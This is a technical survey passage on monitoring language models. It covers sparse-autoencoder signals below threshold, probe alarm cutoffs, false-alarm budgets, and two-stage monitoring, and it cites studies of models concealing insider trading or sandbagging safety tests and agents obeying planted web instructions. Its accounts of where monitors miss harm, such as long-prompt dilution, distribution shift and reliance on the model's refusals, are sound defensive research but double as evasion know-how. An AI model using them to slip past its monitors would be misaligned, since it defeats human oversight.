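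Plain averages need even less storage. Before any ReLU or threshold, a latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so its average over a text equals the pre-activation of the average activation. A builder can save one average activation per prompt, about 4,000 numbers, and later compute any latent's average pre-activation, including for latents nobody thought to watch at the time. The average hides short bursts, so the log should also contain the highest value in each text for every latent on the list.

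## Judging whether activity below the threshold carries meaning

Storing pre-activations is worthwhile only if those below the threshold mean something. Suppose a latent for malicious characters has a threshold of 0.7 and a pre-activation of 0.4 on some token. The model may be representing a faint version of the concept, or the latent's direction may just overlap with those of other concepts active on that token.

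### Two explanations for a small value

If the 0.4 is interference noise, the threshold correctly removes it. Averaged over many texts, values below the threshold should then be no higher in texts with a trace of malice than in similar texts without it. If the 0.4 is a weaker form of the concept, the average should be higher in texts with a trace of malice and rise gradually as the malice becomes more obvious. The texts with the highest values below the threshold should also look like milder versions of the texts above it.

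A value that recurs consistently can still be noise, because the same text always produces the same interference and texts on one topic produce similar amounts. For example, a latent might activate at 0.4 on every text about prisons because its direction overlaps with that of a prison concept.

Both explanations can be true of the same latent. Suppose interference alone gives readings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a faint trace of malice raises the mean to 0.4. A reading of 0.4 is then 7.4 times as likely with the trace as without it. But if only one token in 1,000 has the trace, more than 99% of the readings of 0.4 are noise. Someone who looked at a handful of these tokens would conclude that the threshold was discarding only noise, even though comparing averages between tokens with and without the trace would show a clear difference. So it makes more sense to ask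 whether weak activity carries meaning for one latent and one kind of text than to ask about weak activity in general.

Information can survive below a threshold in small artificial networks. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examined networks in which two features share a dimension in opposite directions and the output for one has gone silent. In all 100 networks of one experiment, the silenced feature still raised its own pre-activation when it appeared alone, but a negative constant kept the output near zero. In another set of 30, the output detected the feature no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.504. Restoring the constant to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.820. Interference also limited detection. The restored output reached 0.946 when the feature appeared alone but 0.840 when unrelated features were also active.

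*SPARC* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model that matches images with text. When part of an input is missing, the vector that summarises the input equals the complete input's vector plus interference at right angles to it, all divided by G, which is 1 over the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If that similarity is 0.8, G is 1.25, and a unit's activation of 1.0 on the complete input falls to 0.8, plus or minus the interference. With a threshold of 0.9, the unit no longer activates, even though the evidence is still present earlier in the network.

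### Latents that switch off

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers make a small change to a text and see which latents are no longer active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 series of sentences, each starting with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and adding up to five compatible adjectives. They always compared the latents on the noun itself. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on the noun should mostly stay active.

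Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. The losses grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth, but the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. In artificial data with known concepts, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of the latents active when the researchers combined two concepts.

Bolik and colleagues then ran the same SAE on the model's earlier layers. In the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun. For these latents, they checked the pre-activation in the layer where the loss occurred. They called it near zero if it was between −θ and θ, where θ is the JumpReLU threshold, and negative if it was lower. On the noun, about 80% of the pre-activations were near zero and few were negative.

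The near-zero values are consistent with the latents having slipped below their thresholds, since a strong opposing signal would have made the values clearly negative. But they don't prove that the information was kept. With a threshold of 0.7, a latent that fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and one that fell from 3.0 to 0 both count as near zero, though the first lost very little and the second lost everything. A latent unrelated to shovels could easily be in that range too. Bolik and colleagues interpret the result as removal rather than suppression. Earlier activity doesn't prove that the information was kept either, because the model may have used it and then overwritten it.

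The 80% figure comes from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. Larger Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B showed a broadly similar pattern, but in Mistral-7B almost all the lost latents were negative. In GPT-2 small, few of the lost latents fell into either category. This may be because the GPT-2 SAEs were TopK, so stronger latents could have displaced a latent whose value was still clearly positive.

To test whether interference explained the losses, Bolik and colleagues took random mixtures of latent directions, scaled them to the length of the noun's activation, and added them to it. In Gemma, positive mixtures switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did in some layers, but they didn't reproduce the increase in losses with depth. The other models responded quite differently to the mixtures, although their losses with real adjectives were similar. The researchers therefore think interference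 may plausibly contribute to the losses but isn't enough to explain them.

Paraphrases are a better test than adjectives because they are meant to preserve meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked which latents of a TopK SAE stayed active when a text was reworded. On GPT-2, latents that had barely made the TopK cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, while those furthest above it dropped out 0.6% of the time. In the larger of the two test sets, rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) stayed active in only 47% of paraphrases.

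Keeping more latents active does not necessarily preserve the rare ones. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128, the survival rate of rare latents fell from about 65% to 50%, even though reconstruction improved. Many more values were then close to the boundary, where a slight rewording could change their order. The researchers also note that some rare latents may respond to particular words, which a paraphrase changes. They leave open whether the latents that dropped out represent lost concepts.

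Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a latent can read zero when its concept is clearly present. They asked a language model to write new texts resembling the ones that activate a given latent. Of 1,347 latents with clear meanings in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Human raters reviewed new texts that had failed to activate their latent and judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

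This measure counts only whether a latent is active, so it doesn't show whether the missed values were just below the threshold or far below it. It would be worth checking the pre-activations of the missed texts. If they were clearly higher than those of unrelated texts, the threshold would be hiding a concept that people can recognise.

### Whether weak activations keep their meaning

A latent's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most strongly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether the meaning is still recognisable in weaker activations. They sorted each latent's activations into deciles by strength, then showed a person or a language model four snippets from one decile and a fifth that didn't activate the latent, and asked which was the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

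The researchers served as the human judges. They found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 latents, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to score lower but agreed well with them about which latents were clear (rank correlation 0.85). Accuracy fell in the lower deciles but stayed well above chance. In those deciles, it stayed above 75% for the clearest latents and fell more sharply for the less clear ones.

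This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use weak activations, but some of the steadiness is built in, because the researchers defined the clearest latents by their average accuracy over all the deciles. Also, even the lowest decile contains only activations that were among the 32 strongest on their token. It seems reasonable to expect that values slightly too weak to be kept mean much the same, but less reasonable to expect this of values close to zero, where interference makes up more of the reading.

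Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five snippets activated the latent but one came from a different decile. When four snippets were from the highest decile and one was from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. When four were weak and one was strong, it identified the odd one only around 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. If strength measured only intensity, both versions should have been about equally easy.

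A weak activation of the malicious-character latent could indicate sarcasm or crime fiction rather than mild malice. Before naming the suspected signal, a builder should read examples from the range of activation strengths in which it occurs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. This error can include weak values that the SAE set to zero, concepts it never learned, and inaccuracies in the concepts it did learn. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of this error a linear formula could predict from the activation. They fitted each formula to 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000.

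About half of the error vector, the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) missed, could be predicted, as could over 90% of its norm, which measures how much the SAE missed on each token. These figures ranged across SAEs from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the norm. Shrinkage, in which the SAE's output loses length, wasn't the main reason. A formula that only restored the lost length would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was around 0.5.

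An SAE's error can be predictable without containing signs of misalignment. Suppose an activation has two entries, and an SAE always rebuilds the first and ignores the second. For an activation of (3, 4), the error is (0, 4). Setting the activation's first entry to zero predicts the error perfectly, whether the second entry tracks deception or the token's position in the sentence.

Engels and colleagues made some progress in finding out what the error represents. They trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error, and the latents from the predictable part were about five percentage points easier to interpret. They suspect that this part contains most of the unlearned concepts. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's text predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the model uses both parts, but the experiment didn't cover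 safety-related behaviour.

The error can contain information about specialised concepts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable, which suggests that they had learned medical concepts the general-purpose ones had missed. The same might well be true of SAEs trained on text about deception or sabotage, but that would need to be tested separately.

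A small total error can also hide a weak signal. In some models, up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along one axis. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that an SAE could therefore explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that axis. A faint sign of misalignment would probably lie outside it too, so the builder should measure the error with the main axis removed.

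### Concepts the autoencoder never learned

Some weak signals have no latent at all. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives an early example. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. One component of the model represents both names when the model computes the answer. Both names mattered, because removing either one from that component changed the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount.

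Their SAEs nevertheless learned many latents for the name that was the answer and few for the repeated name, across a wide range of SAE sizes and L1 penalties. The only obvious difference was that the vectors for the repeated name were slightly shorter. As they artificially weakened the answer's vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name. The researchers call this feature occlusion, and they reproduced it in a simple artificial model.

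Changing the threshold cannot recover a concept lost in this way, because no latent represents it. The information was still in the activations, though. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for each name by averaging the activations of all sentences with that name and subtracting the overall average. This method, like a probe, requires knowing the concept in advance.

They studied one task in one small model, with L1 SAEs, so their result doesn't show how common occlusion is. But newer SAEs also miss concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading SAE types on artificial data with known concepts. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, while explaining about 71% of the variance. An operator who finds no latent for a harmful trait therefore has little reason to conclude that the model doesn't represent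 it.

### Testing a suspected weak signal

Suppose the malicious-character latent never exceeds its threshold of 0.7, but its average pre-activation has risen from 0.05 to 0.25 during fine-tuning. An operator could test whether the rise means anything as follows:

1. Record the pre-activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, including the tokens on which the latent reads zero.
2. Shuffle the "before" and "after" labels within each prompt many times, and count how often the shuffled data give an equally large rise.
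3. Measure the change along random directions and along other latents that are active about equally often.
4. Vary the amount of malice in the text, or of bad data in the training, and check that the pre-activation follows it.
5. Steer the model by adding and removing the direction, with random directions of the same length as a control.
6. Look for the same signal in the reconstruction error.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used unthresholded values in a similar way in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. To find latents that track a token's position in a text, they projected activations onto each latent's decoder direction and ignored the JumpReLU threshold. They expected the direction to carry the information whether or not the latent passed the threshold. Because a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, both the pre-activation and this projection are worth recording.

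Shuffling tests whether the rise could be due to the choice of prompts, but it gives false confidence if the operator picked the latent because it rose the most. Among 65,000 latents with no real change, about two would, on average, rise by more than four standard errors by chance. The operator should therefore choose the latent using half of the prompts and test it on the other half.

Comparing the latent with random directions helps show whether it moved more than everything else did. Each change should be divided by its own standard error, because some directions are noisier than others. If a tenth of the random directions moved as much as the latent, its change isn't unusual. Even with this comparison, a matched harmless training run is still necessary.

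These controls are needed even when the latent has a convincing description. Korznikov and colleagues made SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were partly random, and these scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

The dose test should keep the topic the same while varying the malice. For example, a story about a prison guard could have kind, curt, spiteful and sadistic versions. The made-up readings below show how a weak concept differs from noise.

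| Guard in the story | Pre-activation if weak values carry the concept | Pre-activation if weak values are noise | SAE's output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Curt | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Spiteful | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Sadistic | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Steering tests should include the observed strength, here a rise of 0.2. A push 50 times as large may change the model's answers without showing that the small rise has any effect. At the observed strength, any effect will probably be too small to see in sampled answers, so the operator should measure changes in the probabilities of fixed harmful and harmless answers.

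Sun and colleagues removed the directions of a group of latents and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about the next token. Some had a much larger effect than 50 latents chosen at random as controls, but others in the same group had almost none. They separately steered with pairs of latents and asked a language model which of the two concepts the resulting text matched. For the 11 most successful pairs, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples of each concept came from the same context, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. A steering result from a single prompt may therefore be weak evidence of what a direction means in other contexts.

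For the last check, the operator can split the signal exactly, because the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error. If the activation's projection onto the direction is 0.40 and the reconstruction's is 0.10, the error's is 0.30, and the SAE has dropped most of the signal. If the reconstruction's projection is close to 0.40, other latents represent the signal, and the operator should find out which. If there is no suitable latent, the operator can use labelled examples to train one probe on the raw activations and another on the error, then test both on new texts.

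A signal that passes every check except steering can still serve as an alarm, since an alarm only has to correlate reliably with the harmful trait. But the operator should repeat the checks as training continues, because if the signal doesn't help cause the behaviour, the correlation may disappear while the behaviour remains.

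## Setting the alarm cutoff of a probe or classifier

A signal that tracks harm gives a range of scores, so a monitor needs a cutoff for raising an alarm. The cutoff determines how many bad cases the monitor catches and how many harmless ones someone has to review. Choosing it well requires good data on harmless cases, which is often the harder part to get right.

### From scores to a cutoff

The basic procedure has five steps:

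1. Collect harmless cases that resemble what the monitor will see in use, leaving out any that trained the probe.
2. Decide what share of harmless cases the operator can afford to flag.
3. Score the harmless cases and place the cutoff so that this share lies above it. With 1,000 cases and a budget of 1%, the cutoff is the 11th highest score, and the monitor flags anything higher.
4. Measure recall at that cutoff on known bad cases.
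5. Freeze the cutoff and measure both rates again on new data from other sources.

The second step depends on what counts as one case. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that operators care how many harmless tasks raise a false alarm, while researchers often measure the false alarm rate per dataset row. If a monitor checks each task ten times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will set off at least one alarm. With 20 checks, about 64% will. The operator can avoid this by taking the highest score from each harmless task and using those scores to set the cutoff.

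The number of harmless cases limits how low a false positive rate (FPR) an operator can promise. Suppose the operator sets the cutoff at the highest of m independent harmless scores. The true FPR exceeds 5% only if all m scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. That probability drops below 5% at m = 59, so Gao requires at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% budget. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% budget and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's experiments, a web-browsing agent had only 23 independent harmless task templates, too few even for a 10% budget, so the procedure set no cutoff and the monitor had no false alarms only because it raised no alarms.

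Larger samples still leave some uncertainty. *FARE* (2026), a paper on image forensics, calculates that if a cutoff is set on 10,000 harmless cases to flag 0.1% of them, its true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.048% and 0.171%. That range accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that new cases come from the same source.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a million transcripts include ten bad ones, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%. It will catch nine or ten of the bad transcripts and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. About one alarm in 1,050 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about one in 100,000. By the formula above, confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 harmless transcripts.

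The same monitor's alarms are correct much more often where bad cases are common. Among 1,000 model checkpoints, 100 of them bad, it would raise 95 true alarms and nine false ones. The share of correct alarms in a test therefore means little unless the test has a realistic share of bad cases. For example, McKenzie and colleagues made half of their test cases high-stakes. With 43% recall at a 1% FPR, about 98% of alarms on such a set are correct. Among the million transcripts, the same two rates would give about four true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

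### Weighing false alarms against misses

An operator can start from how bad each of the two errors is, instead of from a budget. Let p be the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more likely that score is in a bad case than in a harmless one.

Among cases with a given score, the bad and harmless ones occur in the proportion p × likelihood ratio to 1 − p. Leaving such a case alone risks the cost of a miss in the first group, and flagging it risks the cost of a false alarm in the second. Flagging is cheaper on average when:

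likelihood ratio > [cost of a false alarm × (1 − p)] / [cost of a miss × p]

If ten cases in a million are bad and a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 10. If only one case in a million is bad, it rises to about 100.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless cases and 3 for bad ones. The likelihood ratio reaches 10 at a score of 2.27, and a cutoff there flags 1.2% of harmless cases and catches 77% of bad ones. The ratio reaches 100 at 3.04, where a cutoff flags 0.12% of harmless cases and catches 49% of bad ones. If bad cases become rarer while the probe and the weight given to each kind of error stay the same, the best cutoff rises and misses a larger share of them. Even the lower cutoff would catch only 10% of fainter bad cases that average 1 instead of 3.

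Kramár and colleagues used weights of this kind to set cutoffs for the probes that check prompts to Gemini for cyberattack requests. They weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. With one set of harmless prompts and one set of attacks, the weighted sum of the two rates is smallest when the probe flags every prompt whose likelihood ratio exceeds 10. If ten requests in a million were attacks, these weights would imply that a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions less than half the weight of missed attacks, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable.

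To apply the rule, a probe's score must be converted into a likelihood ratio. If the probe was trained on equal numbers of bad and harmless cases and its scores are accurate probabilities, a score of q corresponds to a ratio of q/(1 − q), so a ratio of 10 corresponds to a score of about 0.91. But McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' scores were not well calibrated. It is safer to estimate the ratio by counting the bad and harmless held-out cases near each score.

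### What AUROC hides

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, which averages over every possible cutoff, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable. If 2% of harmless cases score above every bad case and the other 98% score below every bad case, the AUROC is 0.98, but a cutoff that flags 1% of harmless cases catches no bad cases.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The paper tested four detectors that read a model's internals, on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. For one family on Llama 2, a detector had an AUROC of 0.94. Changing its cutoff so that it flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts instead of 5.4% raised the share of attacks it caught from 11% to 100%.

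The table shows average results for three of the detectors on Llama 3.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to stored harmful and harmless prompts, layer by layer | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| Similarity of gradients to those of known unsafe prompts | 0.947 | 65% | 20% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |

Their ranking by AUROC is the exact reverse of their ranking by recall at 1%. The linear probe's average recall of 42% was also the highest of any internal detector in the study at that budget.

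Classifiers with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in recall at a low FPR. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions for harmful requests in 12 small models. The difference between average activations had a mean AUROC of 0.975 and caught 71% of harmful requests at a 1% FPR. A direction optimised to rank harmful requests above harmless ones had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80%. A deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

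The most encouraging result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes for deception in Llama 3.3 70B, including cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still did not consider this enough for a robust defence. The 1% was measured on chat unrelated to deception, so honest answers in the same tense situations as the deceptive ones could set off false alarms more often.

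High-stakes conversations were harder to detect. At a 1% false positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of them, and the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55% despite using far more compute.

Deception probes can also fail in ways that no cutoff will fix. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' on ten deception datasets, using a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.69, but it was 0.37 on a dataset where a model under pressure contradicts facts it knows, which means honest answers there tended to score higher than lies. Training the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised that AUROC to 0.70, although the researchers picked those instructions after seeing which worked best.

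Gao used a probe to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in the web and tool content it read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the cutoff for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once in ten attempts.

Training a probe specifically for low false positive rates (FPRs) may help. Gao tested this on predicting refusals, training for FPRs up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory, and a version trained for a 5% limit made recall worse.

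### Cutoffs on new data

A cutoff can raise far more false alarms than intended when the harmless cases it meets later differ from those used to set it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a probe's cutoff to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. It blocked 1.8% of that collection, but 26% of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones and 15% of another harmless set designed to expose needless refusals.

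Prompts from real users cause the same problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set cutoffs for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. The detector that compares distances flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from one source, depending on the model. Setting new cutoffs on real prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%. The linear probe's average recall then fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna, because much of the original recall had come from flagging too many prompts.

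Monitors of AI agents can also raise more false alarms than intended when their inputs change. Gao's cutoffs, set to flag at most 10% of harmless cases, flagged 19% to 20% of them in new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested an alarm based on text similarity, with a cutoff high enough that none of 192 harmless replies triggered it. On new request templates and source formats, the alarm flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's. For the first model, raising the cutoff to this level also reduced the real problems caught from 11 out of 19 to one.

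| Source of the cutoff | Harmless cases flagged there | New harmless data | Harmless cases flagged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | 1.8% | Counterparts of harmful prompts | 26% |
| Curated instructions (Tehabsim and colleagues) | about 5% | Prompts from real users | 12–27% |
| Agent tasks (Gao) | at most 10% intended | New agent tasks | 19–20% |
| Agent replies (*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*) | 0% | New templates and formats | 7.8% and 35.9% |

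Sometimes the probe itself is at fault. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes to separate ordinary instructions from plainly harmful ones and chose cutoffs that caught about 95% of the harmful ones, a rule that doesn't limit false alarms. The probe on Llama 3.1 flagged none of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, but it flagged 69 of 70 harmless requests that were each paired with a harmful request on the same topic. One such request might be to analyse malware during an authorised investigation, which shares most of its vocabulary with a request to deploy the malware.

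Schwarz chose new cutoffs on the matched pairs, but the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33% across five models. Probes trained on matched pairs reduced this to between 4% and 11% in the three models tested. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original probes had mostly learned to recognise dangerous topics.

Adding examples of one missed harm to a detector can reduce its recall on others. Tehabsim and colleagues took the 800 harmful prompts that the distance-based detector uses for comparison and replaced 200 of them with examples resembling one jailbreak family. On Llama 3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, recall for the target family also fell, and average recall for the others dropped from 47% to 10%.

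A cutoff can also stop working when the monitored model changes. This happened to the trait monitor after a switch from LoRA to full fine-tuning, although its ranking remained good and a lower cutoff would have helped. Llorente-Saguer found a worse case in Gemma 3. The base model's direction for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.92 in the instruction-tuned version, but its recall at a 1% FPR was 17.5%, compared with 75% for a direction fitted to the tuned model. Resetting the cutoff doesn't fix this, because the 17.5% was already measured with a cutoff suited to the tuned model. In the other three model families, the base model's direction worked nearly as well as one fitted to the tuned model.

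An operator can detect some of these failures without labels. When nearly all live traffic is harmless, the share flagged is almost the same as the FPR. If a cutoff meant for a 1% FPR suddenly flags 5% of traffic, either the traffic has changed or something has gone badly wrong, and reading a random sample of the alarms should show which.

### Comparing a monitor with the model's own refusals

A chat model already refuses some harmful requests, so a monitor is useful to the extent that it catches the ones the model would answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of detecting harm from activations in 15 open models. Their test set included harmful requests with misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics, and harmless requests that sounded alarming or used similar tactics.

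One study compared a monitor with models' own refusals at the same false alarm rate. For each model, it set the monitor's cutoff so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, caught 23% when it read the last token of the request and 44% when it read the last token before the reply.

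That improvement is less useful than it sounds, because the activation just before the reply reflects the model's decision about whether to refuse as well as the content of the request. To separate the two, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. If a monitor's score depends only on the request, it should be about the same in both models. If it depends on the decision, it should be higher in the model that refused. Scores from the end of the request mostly fitted the first pattern, and Latent Guard's scores from just before the reply fitted the second. Across all 38 methods, only those that tracked the model's own decision clearly outperformed its refusals as a detector.

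Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched for standard refusal phrases, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. An audit of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

The version of Latent Guard that caught 44% overall flagged about 94% of the harmful prompts that the models refused, but only 18% of those they answered. A monitor like this could fail badly on a misaligned model, because a model fully willing to do something harmful gives no sign of refusing. Anyone testing a monitor should therefore report its recall separately for harmful cases where the model complies.

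The choice of harmless data mattered here too. Mishra and colleagues used harmless requests containing alarming words to set the cutoff of a linear probe that read the end of the request. At the same false alarm rate on those requests, the probe did far better than the models' refusals. But it flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4% of them.

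### Combining the scores of many tokens

Most probes score every token, and the monitor combines those scores into one number for the whole text. It can take their mean or maximum, or it can use a rolling mean, which averages each short run of tokens, such as ten in a row, and keeps the highest average. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights learned from examples.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens whose scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful phrase adds 2 to the scores of ten consecutive tokens. The mean rises by 0.02, which is less than its standard error of 0.03. The maximum hardly changes either, because the highest score in the phrase will be about 3.5, and chance produces a score of about 3.2 somewhere in the text. Only a ten-token rolling mean shows the phrase clearly, because it reaches about 2 there and chance rarely pushes it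 above 1.3. A slight rise on every token is easiest to see in the mean of the whole text, for the same reason that it helps to average before thresholding.

When the cutoff applies to the maximum token score, longer texts cause more false alarms because each extra token is another chance for a high score. A cutoff of 4.3 would flag about 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, but practically every harmless text of a million tokens. With attention, a harmful token is easier to miss in a longer text because the weights must add up to one. A harmful token with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token gets about half of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1% in a text of a million.

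Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they tested their probes on very long prompts, of which the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. Every probe in the table except the last was trained only on shorter prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
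| Highest-scoring tokens, after training with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, keeping the highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The windowed probe was nearly as good as the one trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. Each probe kept one cutoff for all prompt lengths. A separate cutoff for long prompts would change these figures, but it couldn't restore a signal that averaging had diluted.

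McKenzie and colleagues found that for high-stakes conversations, averages generally beat the maximum, and a probe that read only the last token did consistently badly. The maximum came close to the averages on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to show that the stakes were high.

What a probe learns to detect can matter more than which tokens it reads. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes in different ways. The instructions that defined honesty and deception during training explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of tokens explained less than 1%. They compared averages over different parts of the answer, not averages with maximums, so their result doesn't contradict the table. A monitor for an unknown form of misalignment should probably record a mean, a rolling mean and a maximum, each with its own cutoff. Each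 cutoff adds false alarms, so the operator has to divide the false-alarm budget among them.

### Passing cases to a second reader

A low cutoff catches more weak signals but creates too many alarms for people to review. In two-stage monitoring, a probe with a low cutoff passes suspicious cases to a second monitor that uses more compute, usually a language model instructed to look for harm. The faint cases in the earlier example average 1 on a scale where harmless cases average 0. A cutoff with a 1% FPR catches 9% of them, one with a 10% FPR catches 39%, and one with a 30% FPR catches 68%.

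Suppose the probe passes on 10% of the million transcripts and catches 99% of the bad ones, and the second reader has an FPR of 1% and a recall of 95%. The reader then processes about 100,000 transcripts instead of a million, raises about 1,000 false alarms, and catches about nine of the ten bad transcripts on average. The last two figures assume that the probe's and the reader's errors are independent. If the probe also gives a high score to every harmless transcript the reader would wrongly flag, all 10,000 false alarms the reader would raise on the full million remain. The reader never sees the transcripts the probe doesn't pass on, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the probe's.

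Kramár and colleagues used two cutoffs. Their system accepts a request if the probe's score is below the lower cutoff, flags it if the score is above the higher one, and sends it to a Gemini model if the score falls in between. With about 8% of requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request also had a lower error than Flash. These comparisons are highly uncertain, and most of the error ranges overlap. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes against misuse in Gemini.

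Adding Flash as a second stage does not help much if harmful requests get past both it and the probe. On harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Requests that the probe confidently accepts never reach Flash, so a builder should measure how many harmful requests fall below the lower cutoff.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model beat using either alone with the same amount of compute. Their probes had much better recall at FPRs of 20% to 40%, which would be unacceptable for blocking users but could be reasonable for a first filter. The researchers sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. Choosing cases near the median makes sense when half of the cases are high-stakes, as in their tests. In traffic with ten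 bad cases in a million, the median case is almost certainly harmless, so the language model should get the highest-scoring cases instead.

### Setting cutoffs for a model in training

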